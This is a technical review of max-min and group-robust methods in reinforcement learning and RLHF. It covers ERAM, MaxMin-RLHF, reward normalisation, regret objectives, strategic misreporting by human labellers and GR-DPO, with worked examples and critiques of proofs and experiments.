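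ERAM also requires much less computation, updating 13,704 parameters on the four-road problem instead of 274,084 and training in 111 minutes instead of 346. Byeon and colleagues chose the adversary's two settings separately for each traffic scenario from a grid of 63 combinations, and they found ERAM more sensitive to these settings when the update kept almost nothing of the previous weights. They report only minimum returns for these comparisons, so any loss in average return is unknown.

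They also caution that the max-min criterion works best when all components have the same units, as waiting times on four roads do. The solution makes the returns equal where it can, so it depends on their scale. In the three-action example, doubling the numbers on the second component without changing the underlying problem would move the max-min policy from an even split to playing $a_1$ two thirds of the time. Park and colleagues use this dependence by multiplying the rewards by chosen factors, which lets a designer select other trade-offs.

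### What the convergence proofs cover

According to Byeon and colleagues, the 2024 algorithm guarantees convergence only for the average of its iterates, so the current policy may keep oscillating around the solution, as they show on small random problems. For ERAM they prove last-iterate convergence, which means that the current policy and weights converge. The proof covers softmax policies on problems small enough to store in a table. At each iteration, the error is multiplied by a constant of at most $1-\varepsilon^2/2$. The learner has to move faster than the adversary, so the policy's step size is proportional to $\varepsilon$ while the adversary's is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Errors of size $\delta$ in the value estimates add a term proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon^2$ to the final error.

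The theorem has a demanding condition, however. It requires

$$\tau\;\ge\;\frac{12K\,(r_{\max}+\alpha\log|A|)^2}{\alpha(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\alpha$ is again the entropy coefficient of the policy. In the smallest of the tabular experiments there are two actions and two components, with $\gamma=0.95$, $\alpha=0.05$ and rewards between 1 and 20. If the largest reward is close to 20, the condition asks for a $\tau$ of about $3\times10^{10}$. No discounted sum of rewards in that problem can exceed 400, so the resulting weights would be equal to within one part in ten million, and the objective would be the average in all but name. Byeon and colleagues also show that the regularised solution is close to the max-min one when both entropy coefficients are small, but the two results do not apply together here.

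The experiments used $\tau=0.05$, far outside the theorem's range, and ERAM still converged. Its distance from equilibrium fell quickly on problems of three sizes, with 50 random instances of each. The theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence but may be far from necessary. So far, the evidence that ERAM converges on a real max-min problem is experimental. ARAM, which scored best, has no convergence proof.

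The same two-player structure appears when the worst case is over tasks. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026), an adversary shifts training towards some tasks, with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial distribution. The penalty ensures that every task keeps a minimum share of training. The proof bounds how much each player loses over all rounds relative to its best fixed choice, then combines the two bounds.

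In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) impose safety as a constraint instead of including it in the reward vector. They note that treating safety as another objective does not in general guarantee it. They combine the remaining rewards using a smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which penalises the largest weighted shortfalls from the best value that each reward could reach safely. For finite states and actions, they prove that with high probability every policy executed during $T$ episodes of learning satisfies the constraints, and that the final policy is within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the optimum.

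That final policy comes from averaging occupancies over the episodes. Since returns are linear in the occupancy, the averaged policy's returns are the average of the returns over the episodes. In the three-action example, a learner that spent half its episodes on $a_1$ and half on $a_2$ would end up with the fair coin, which picks each action half the time. The zero-violation guarantee requires the learner to know in advance a policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller as this policy. Without such a policy, they can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues.

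## MaxMin-RLHF: the worst-served group of people

A traffic simulator measures the waiting time on every road, so the designer can compute each reward directly. When the rewards stand for groups of people, developers have to learn them from comparisons, often without knowing who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF for this case. It sorts people into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy on the reward of the group that the policy currently serves worst.

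### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose that 80% of the people who compare responses A and B belong to a majority that picks A nine times out of ten. The other 20% belong to a minority that picks B nine times out of ten. In the pooled data A wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of the comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these data gives A a lead of $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$, although A's lead is 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the general version, in which the usual loss on pooled comparisons fits the mixture

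$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_u\eta(u)\,p_u^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x).$$

Here $p_u^*$ is the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers $y_1$, and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, not the step size $\eta$ from the multiplicative-weights update.

Pooling averages the probabilities rather than the rewards. Averaging the rewards, weighted by group size, would give A a lead of 1.32 instead of 1.05. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the difference reverses the ranking. Nine people in ten slightly prefer the second of two responses (a reward of 1 against 0.5), and the tenth finds it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The first response has the higher average reward (0.5 against −0.1), but the second wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled model ranks it higher. With more than two responses, pooled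 training ranks each one by its Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. A pooled reward model is therefore a poor substitute for the average objective, which matters for the experiments below.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how badly the pooled model fits a group. They assume that rewards are linear, $r_\phi(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a vector of known features and $\phi$ holds the learned coefficients. Let $\phi^*$ reproduce the mixture and $\phi_u^*$ the preferences of group $u$. Their Lemma 1 states that

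$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

$D$ is an upper bound on the length of the feature vector. The diversity between two groups is the total variation distance between their preferences. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. $\epsilon$ is the diversity between $u$ and some reference group $j$, minus the largest diversity between $j$ and any group other than $u$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the diversity between them, which is 0.8 in the example.

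The proof first shows that preference probabilities change by at most $4D$ per unit change in $\phi$, so a large gap in probabilities implies a large gap in coefficients. It then uses the triangle inequality to show that group $u$ lies at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ from the mixture. In the example this distance is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, which equals the gap between the minority's 10% and the pooled 74%.

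Theorem 1 carries the result over to the policy. Write $F_u(\pi)$ for group $u$'s expected reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi_u^*$ for the policy that maximises it, and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ for the policy trained on the pooled reward. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$, and the theorem states that

$$\text{Align-Gap}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

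Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix built from the features. $L_\pi$ is the maximum rate at which the log-probability of a response can change with its probability, which equals one over the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. $L_\pi$ is enormous for a language model, so the lower bound is close to zero and shows only the direction of the effect.

The factor $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ in the published lower bound should be squared. The appendix first derives a lower bound proportional to $\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|^2$ and then inserts Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma gives $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2/(16D^2)$, but the proof squares only the $4D$. Because $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is below one, the published bound is larger than the proof supports. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and a 20% minority, the squared factor is 0.0064 instead of 0.08.

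$L_\pi$ should also be squared for the same reason, and the proof drops a normalising constant that depends on the prompt. Without that constant, two rewards that differ by the same amount on every response appear to lead to different policies, when they lead to the same one.

The qualitative conclusion does not depend on these steps, because the closed-form solution for $\pi_u^*$ gives the gap exactly:

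$$F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*).$$

The gap is zero only if the policy already matches the group's ideal one. With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that picks A and B equally often, the example works out as follows:

| Policy trained on | Probability of A | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Average by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.31 |
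| Average of the two groups' rewards | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| Max-min over the two groups' rewards | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The pooled reward leaves the minority with a gap eleven times as large as the majority's. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this, since no single policy can match two different ideals and MaxMin-RLHF leaves a gap as well. Here it evens out the gaps but makes the average gap larger. Averaging the two rewards leaves this minority slightly worse off than the pooled model does, so learning the groups' rewards separately does not help a minority unless the developer also combines them differently.

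### Finding the groups and training on the worst-served one

If the developer does not know the groups, MaxMin-RLHF infers them with a form of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting the model. The whole procedure is:

1. Start with one reward model per group. The developer chooses the number of groups.
2. For each person, multiply the probabilities that each reward model gives to that person's choices, and assign the person to the model with the highest product.
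3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy and pick the group with the lowest.
5. Make a PPO update on that group's reward, with the KL penalty, and return to step 4.

The clustering needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one. Steps 2 and 3 use only differences between rewards, but step 4 compares their absolute levels.

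Steps 4 and 5 put all the weight on one group at a time. Sagawa and colleagues found this kind of rule unstable for classifiers. The algorithm also returns the last policy instead of an average over the rounds, so if training cycles between two groups, the result depends on when it stops.

### The experiments

The small test used GPT-2 to write film reviews. An 80% majority preferred positive sentiment, and a 20% minority preferred brevity. A sentiment classifier determined the majority's choices, while the minority always preferred the shorter response. Training on the pooled reward produced very positive but long reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues plot these results but don't report the values.

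This is an easy case for the max-min objective because the two groups' preferences conflict little. The majority hardly cares about length and the minority hardly cares about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of user groups with opposed preferences. In P1, group A wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In P2, A wanted concise answers and B wanted very informative ones. In P3, A wanted friendly and funny answers and B wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, following a written instruction for each preference. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth iteration, the clustering had put every user in the right group.

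Chakraborty and colleagues first fitted a single reward model to P1 data with different proportions of A and B users, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

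At 2:1, the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. A developer might not notice, because if the test data had the same 10:1 mix as the training data, the overall accuracy would be 0.689, about the same as with balanced groups.

They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's taste. The win rates, in percent, were:

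| Method | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

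MaxMin-RLHF has the highest win rate for group B on all three datasets, and its win rate for group A is always within about one point of the best. Taken at face value, these results mean that the method helps the minority with almost no harm to the majority.

However, the evaluation used only 50 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 10. On P3, MaxMin-RLHF leads the balanced (1:1) single reward by 1.9 and 2.9 points, which is well within noise. Its lead over the 10:1 model for P3B is 10.6 points, or about one standard error. Averaged over the three datasets, its lead over the 10:1 models for group B is 11.8 points, about twice the standard error. Its average lead over the 1:1 models across all six groups is 2.9 points, with a standard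 error of about 4. These standard errors are rough and probably somewhat too large, because all the methods answered the same prompts.

The most reliable finding is therefore that a single reward model fitted to lopsided data serves the minority badly. The evidence for maximizing the minimum reward is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for the clustering and give only one MaxMin result per dataset, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on 1:1 data. MaxMin's advantage over that model is within the noise.

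Every baseline also uses a single reward model trained on pooled data. None fits two reward models and trains on their average, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of learning the groups' rewards from the benefit of taking the minimum.

GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the answers, working each time from a clear description of the taste to apply. Real people disagree within groups and give noisier preferences, which would make the clustering and the reward models less accurate.

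### Minorities too small to learn from

MaxMin-RLHF protects a minority only as well as it can estimate the minority's reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review test with different minority shares. As the share fell, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority increasingly badly, and much worse than a policy with access to the true rewards. The minority came close to parity with the majority only once its share reached about 20%, the share in the original experiment.

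With a separate reward model for each group, the error bound scales as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. If a minority supplies 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, its bound is ten times as wide as it would be with the whole dataset. The adversary then puts its weight on the reward the developer knows least about, and the policy can exploit the errors in that reward model.

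Mukherjee and colleagues keep the max-min objective but change the reward models. They write each group's coefficients as $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where the matrix $B$ describes a small number of traits and is shared by all groups, and $w_u$ gives group $u$'s mix of those traits as non-negative weights that sum to one. All the comparisons help to estimate $B$, so only the few weights in $w_u$ must be estimated from the minority's own data. Their error bound shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. They tested the method on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, and claim a gain of up to 20% in win rate over MaxMin-RLHF.

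The method relies on the groups having something in common. If nearly all the data come from the majority, the majority mostly determines which traits $B$ contains. Since the weights cannot be negative, a minority that dislikes what the majority likes needs its own trait in $B$, which must again be estimated from the minority's few comparisons.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show that the max-min objective needs more samples than ordinary RLHF, with the extra number of order $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference in entropy between the groups' ideal policies. Halving that difference multiplies the term by 16. Entropy matters because, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. This is the group with the weakest preferences, which most people would not usually call the worst off.

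### Which group is worst off?

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt doesn't change any choice probabilities. The constant can be different for each prompt and group.

In the example, suppose the majority's rewards for A and B are 2.2 and 0, and the minority's are 0 and 2.2. The max-min policy then chooses A half the time. Adding 3 to both of the minority's rewards fits the same data equally well, because the minority still picks B nine times out of ten. But its rewards are now 3 and 5.2, so the majority is always the worst-off group and the policy chooses A 90% of the time. Subtracting 3 instead also fits the data equally well, but the minority is then always the worst-off group and the policy chooses A 10% of the time.

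Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They consider any rule $f$ that combines the groups' rewards for a response into one number, and require it to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Since the constants are arbitrary, the difference in $f$ between two responses can depend only on the differences in their rewards. Under mild regularity conditions, $f$ must then be a weighted sum plus a constant, which rules out the minimum.

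MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over the groups' expected rewards, so the constants for individual prompts average out to one unknown number per group. This is a smaller problem than one unknown per prompt, but it is still enough to produce the three policies above.

The average has a related weakness, which is that the policy that maximizes it depends on the scale of each group's rewards, though not on added constants. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that scale depends on how consistently people choose, so a group that answers carelessly gets small reward differences and has little influence on the average.

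The usual reply is to normalise the rewards. Wang and colleagues consider this essential for max-min training and list several methods from the literature, such as subtracting the reward of the least-liked response, or subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Their own choice is

$$\mathcal{P}(r_u)=r_u-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp(r_u/\beta).$$

Each method removes the arbitrary constant, but they put the zero point in different places. Suppose group 1 strongly prefers A (rewards of 4 and 0) and group 2 mildly prefers B (rewards of 0 and 1). With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the max-min policies are:

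| Normalisation | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Subtract the reward of the least-liked response | 0.27 |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues' operator | 0.74 |

The first method favours the group that cares less, because that group's reward can never exceed 1, so it usually counts as the worst off. The last method favours the group that cares more. Choosing a normalisation method therefore requires deciding how to compare people, and that decision cannot be made from the comparison data.

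### Regret instead of reward

A principled way to choose the zero point is to compare each group's reward with the highest it could have had. The alignment gap in Theorem 1 measures this shortfall, called the group's regret. Any constant added to a group's reward appears in both terms and cancels. The objective is then to minimise the largest regret rather than maximise the lowest reward.

Wang and colleagues' normalisation turns out to do exactly this. Their operator equals $\beta\log(\pi_u^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and substituting it into the max-min objective gives

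$$\min_u\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathcal{P}(r_u)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\max_u\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*).$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the largest alignment gap. In the last example, choosing A with probability 0.74 leaves both groups with a gap of 0.48. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) pursue a similar aim without an explicit reward model. Shirali and colleagues describe that method as combining DPO with expectation-maximisation to minimise a form of worst-case regret across user types.

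Shirali and colleagues' proposition does not apply to regret, because a response's regret depends on the rewards of the other available responses as well as its own. This means the choice between two responses can depend on a third. Suppose response A is worth 4 to the first group and 1 to the second, and B is worth 2 to both. The largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so A is the better choice. If a response C worth 0 to the first group and 5 to the second becomes available, the second group's best outcome rises to 5. The largest regrets become 4 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so B is now the best choice.

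*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates each stakeholder's utility directly, because a bound on regret for one set of feasible policies does not generally hold for another. The estimates remain useful when the available policies change. A developer who retrains a language model under new restrictions faces a similar change.

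### Harsanyi's objection

Even if rewards are perfectly comparable, one can doubt that the worst-off group should come first. Chakraborty and colleagues take the egalitarian rule from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The best-known similar principle in philosophy is John Rawls's, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that such a rule lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to everyone else. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the highest average utility.

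In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups receive summaries. The first group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short ones 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium ones 1 and the others 0. A policy that alternates between long and short summaries gives the groups average rewards of 2, 2 and 0. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the max-min policy always writes medium summaries and gives every group 1. Many people would accept that exchange. But if the third group's reward for medium summaries were only 0.01, the max-min policy would stay the same, and compared with alternating, the first two groups would each lose 1 so that the third could gain 0.01.

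Rawls held that his principle was for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions, so the example does not refute him. But it is a reason not to use the pure minimum for every training run. A mixture of the average and the minimum avoids the extreme result. In the original example, the mixture selects medium summaries once the minimum has more than 25% of the weight. With the reward of 0.01, the minimum would need more than 98.5%.

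The objective also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. A group with 1% of the people counts as much toward the minimum as one with 60%, and splitting a group in two can create a new worst-off group. Sen's rule applies to individuals, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages within each group, so it doesn't protect a badly served person in a group that does well overall.

### Gains from misreporting

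If the policy serves whoever seems worst off, people have a reason to seem worse off than they are. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated this way, using an example with two labellers and two actions. Action $a$ is worth 1/2 to both labellers. Action $b$ is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. If both are honest, the max-min choice is $a$, and the first labeller gets 1/2. If the first labeller instead answers the comparisons as if $a$ were worth 0, the lowest reported reward is 0 for $a$ and 3/8 for $b$, so the algorithm chooses $b$ and the first labeller gets 3/4.

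The example assumes that the policy must choose a single action. If the policy can randomise, the incentive to lie is smaller but remains. With the lie, the policy chooses $b$ four times in seven, so the first labeller gets 9/14, or about 0.64, and the second drops from 0.50 to 0.43.

A group can still gain by exaggerating its preference when the objective uses regret. In the earlier example with a strong preference for A and a mild one for B, the second group picks B in 73% of comparisons when it answers honestly. If it picked B 98% of the time instead, its preference would appear as strong as the first group's, and the probability of A would fall from 0.74 to 0.50.

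The average objective is also open to manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest labeller reduces average welfare from near its maximum to almost zero by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also prove that if a method makes honesty the best strategy for each of $k$ labellers, its average welfare can be as low as $1/k$ of the optimum in the worst case, even with unlimited data. They do this by constructing a voting rule from the training method and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which any voting rule with at least three possible winners is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

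How much this matters depends on whether labellers care about the resulting model and know how their answers affect it. One person in a large group has little influence on that group's reward model, but a small bloc that answers alike could have much more influence, because the clustering step might give it its own reward model. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats alignment to groups with different preferences as partly a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants act in their own interest.

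To limit what labellers can gain by lying, Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a reward to each labeller, take the median of each coefficient across labellers, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. Exaggerating gains a labeller little because raising an already high value doesn't move the median. With $k$ labellers, $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The shortfall in average welfare has one part that shrinks as $\sqrt{d/k}$ and another that grows as $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so if the number of labellers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

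The guarantee assumes that the policy can set each feature's average independently. That seems unlikely for text, where more thorough answers are usually longer. The median also reflects the labellers in the middle, so it protects a minority with unusual tastes no better than majority rule would.

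## Group robust training: preference data by country, reasoning prompts by difficulty

MaxMin-RLHF trains a single policy for people with different preferences whose groups are not labeled. Often, however, the developer has a group label for each training example, such as the country of the person who answered or the topic of the question. Group DRO uses these labels to train on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

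Group DRO helps large networks only with strong regularisation, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has no high-loss group left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks by combining group DRO with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large parameters. The extra regularisation was not needed for good average accuracy, so a developer who tunes for average accuracy would have no reason to add it.

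### The DPO loss

Ramesh and colleagues bring group DRO to preference data through DPO. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

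$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write the remaining difference as a margin,

$$h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

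The probability that people prefer $y_w$ is then $\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, and fitting the policy to a dataset $\mathcal D$ means minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l))\big].$$

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winning response and halves that of the losing one, then with $\beta=1$ the policy implies that people pick the winner 80% of the time, and the loss on this comparison falls to 0.22.

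A gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$, the probability that the policy gives to the opposite of the label. Comparisons that the policy ranks contrary to the label therefore change it most, even when the label is wrong.

### The worst-group version

Suppose there are $K$ groups and group $g$ supplies the comparisons $\mathcal D_g$. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name or a description of it to the prompt, which turns $x$ into $x_g$, and minimise the highest group loss:

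$$\min_\pi\max_g\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)=\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\in\Delta_K}\sum_{g=1}^K\lambda_g\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g).$$

The groups in GR-DPO can be people, topics or tasks, such as mathematics and physics questions. Its loss measures how badly the policy predicts a group's choices, whereas MaxMin-RLHF uses the reward the group gets. The arbitrary constants that made rewards hard to compare between groups cancel in the margin, so they don't affect GR-DPO's loss.

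The training algorithm handles one comparison at a time:

1. Draw group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, where $N_g$ is the group's number of comparisons and $N$ the total. Draw one comparison from that group.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ of this comparison under the current policy and multiply $\lambda_g$ by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the policy's parameters for this comparison, scaled by $N\lambda_g/N_g$ with the new weight.

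The second and third steps are the multiplicative-weights update, with losses in place of rewards. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how rarely small groups come up. In a dataset with a 20:80 split, the smaller group comes up once in five draws and each draw counts five times, while a draw from the larger group counts 1.25 times. On average, the push on a group's weight depends on its mean loss and not on its size. Because the updates multiply, the weights reflect all the loss that a group has accumulated during training. (The printed algorithm defines $\ell$ without its minus sign, which would lower the weight of the worst group. The convergence proof has the correct sign.)

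For the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the expected worst-group loss exceeds the optimum by at most

$$2\sqrt{10\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\cdot\frac{R^2G^2+KM^2\ln K}{T}},$$

where $R$ bounds the size of the parameters, $G$ the gradient and $M$ the loss of a single comparison. The error shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, the same rate as for ordinary group DRO. It grows when one group is very small, since that group then causes rare but large updates. They also analyse an algorithm that draws every group equally often. In the bound this replaces $N/\min_gN_g$ by $K$, which is never larger, but they found proportional sampling more stable numerically.

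The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters. DPO satisfies this when the developer trains only the last layer of the network and the reference policy is uniform, because the loss then reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The loss is no longer convex once training changes the deeper layers. The guarantee also applies to the average of the parameters across training steps, but the algorithm returns the final parameters.

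### When the prompt names the group

A developer could instead fit the rewards in the ordinary way and apply the worst case afterwards, by looking for the policy that maximises the lowest KL-penalised reward of any group. Ramesh and colleagues show that the ordinary solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_g)\exp(r(x_g,y)/\beta)/Z(x_g)$, is still optimal. The prompt includes the group's name, so the policy can answer each group separately, and improving its answers for Egypt doesn't worsen its answers for Japan. The ordinary solution therefore maximises every group's KL-penalised reward, including the lowest.

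Their Proposition 2 follows from this. Since the relation between policy and reward is the same as before, substituting it into the worst-group reward loss gives the GR-DPO loss again. The preprint instead substitutes it into the ordinary reward loss, which would give only ordinary DPO. In the conference version, Ramesh and colleagues correct this and state that making only the policy step robust does not improve robustness.

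The same reasoning applies to GR-DPO itself. If the policy is flexible enough to fit each group separately, the policy with the lowest average loss also has the lowest worst-group loss. To see when the two objectives part, take two groups that compare the same pair of responses. In group 1, which supplies 80% of the data, people pick A nine times out of ten. In group 2 they pick A six times out of ten. With $\beta=1$, the results are:

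| Policy | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared margin, trained on the average | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| One shared margin, trained on the worst group | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A separate margin for each group | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

When each group has its own margin, lowering one group's loss doesn't raise another's. Training on the average reaches the last row, and training on the worst group can reach it too, although the worst-group objective would have the same value for any group 1 loss up to 0.67. The objectives conflict only if the groups have to share parameters. Limited data and limited training can also make their results differ, because extra weight on a group that learns slowly lets it catch up before training stops.

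The example also shows a weakness of comparing groups by their loss. People in group 2 disagree among themselves, so no policy can get their loss below 0.67, and they remain the worst group. With a shared margin, the adversary puts all its weight on them, and group 1's loss rises from 0.34 to 0.55. GR-DPO does not subtract the lowest loss that each group could reach. Doing so would turn this into a regret objective and remove the bias towards groups with noisy preferences.

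Ramesh and colleagues do offer the mixture from the first section, with losses in place of rewards. It gives weight $1-\chi$ to a fixed weighted average of the group losses and weight $\chi$ to the highest group loss. If the fixed weights are proportional to group size, $\chi=0$ is ordinary DPO. In the shared-margin example, $\chi=0.5$ gives group losses of 0.42 and 0.71 and an average loss of 0.48. Compared with $\chi=0$, the worst group's loss falls by about 80% as much as it would at $\chi=1$, while the average loss rises by only 30% as much. The paper leaves the tuning of $\chi$ to future work.

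### Tests on synthetic data

GR-IPO is the same method with a different loss. Most preference datasets include each pair of responses only once, so the preferred response appears to win every time. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin $h_\pi$ grows, so training can push the other response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss $(h_\pi-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which is lowest when the margin is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. GR-IPO minimises the highest group average of this loss. When only the last layer is trainable, each policy update is a weighted least-squares problem with an exact solution.

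The synthetic tests have two groups, eight actions and a state of two numbers between 0 and 1. The policy has four coefficients, which both groups share. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on 300 comparisons and repeated each test with 20 random seeds. They compared the robust methods with ordinary DPO and IPO and with importance sampling, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. They measured the highest validation loss of any group and the highest reward error, which is the reward a group loses because the policy prefers the wrong action.

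In the main version, the features swap places between the two groups, and the true reward coefficients swap with them. The swaps cancel, so both groups have exactly the same reward function. The groups conflict only because the policy has four shared coefficients and cannot follow the swap. A policy with separate coefficients for each group would have no conflict. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of limited capacity, but it provides little evidence about groups that actually disagree.

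When the groups differed only in size, with a 20:80 split, the robust methods did best on the worst group but were only slightly ahead of importance sampling, which already corrects for size. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn because of its response pairs, importance sampling was identical to ordinary training, and the robust methods beat both. They again had a clear lead when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. The paper plots these results without printing the values.

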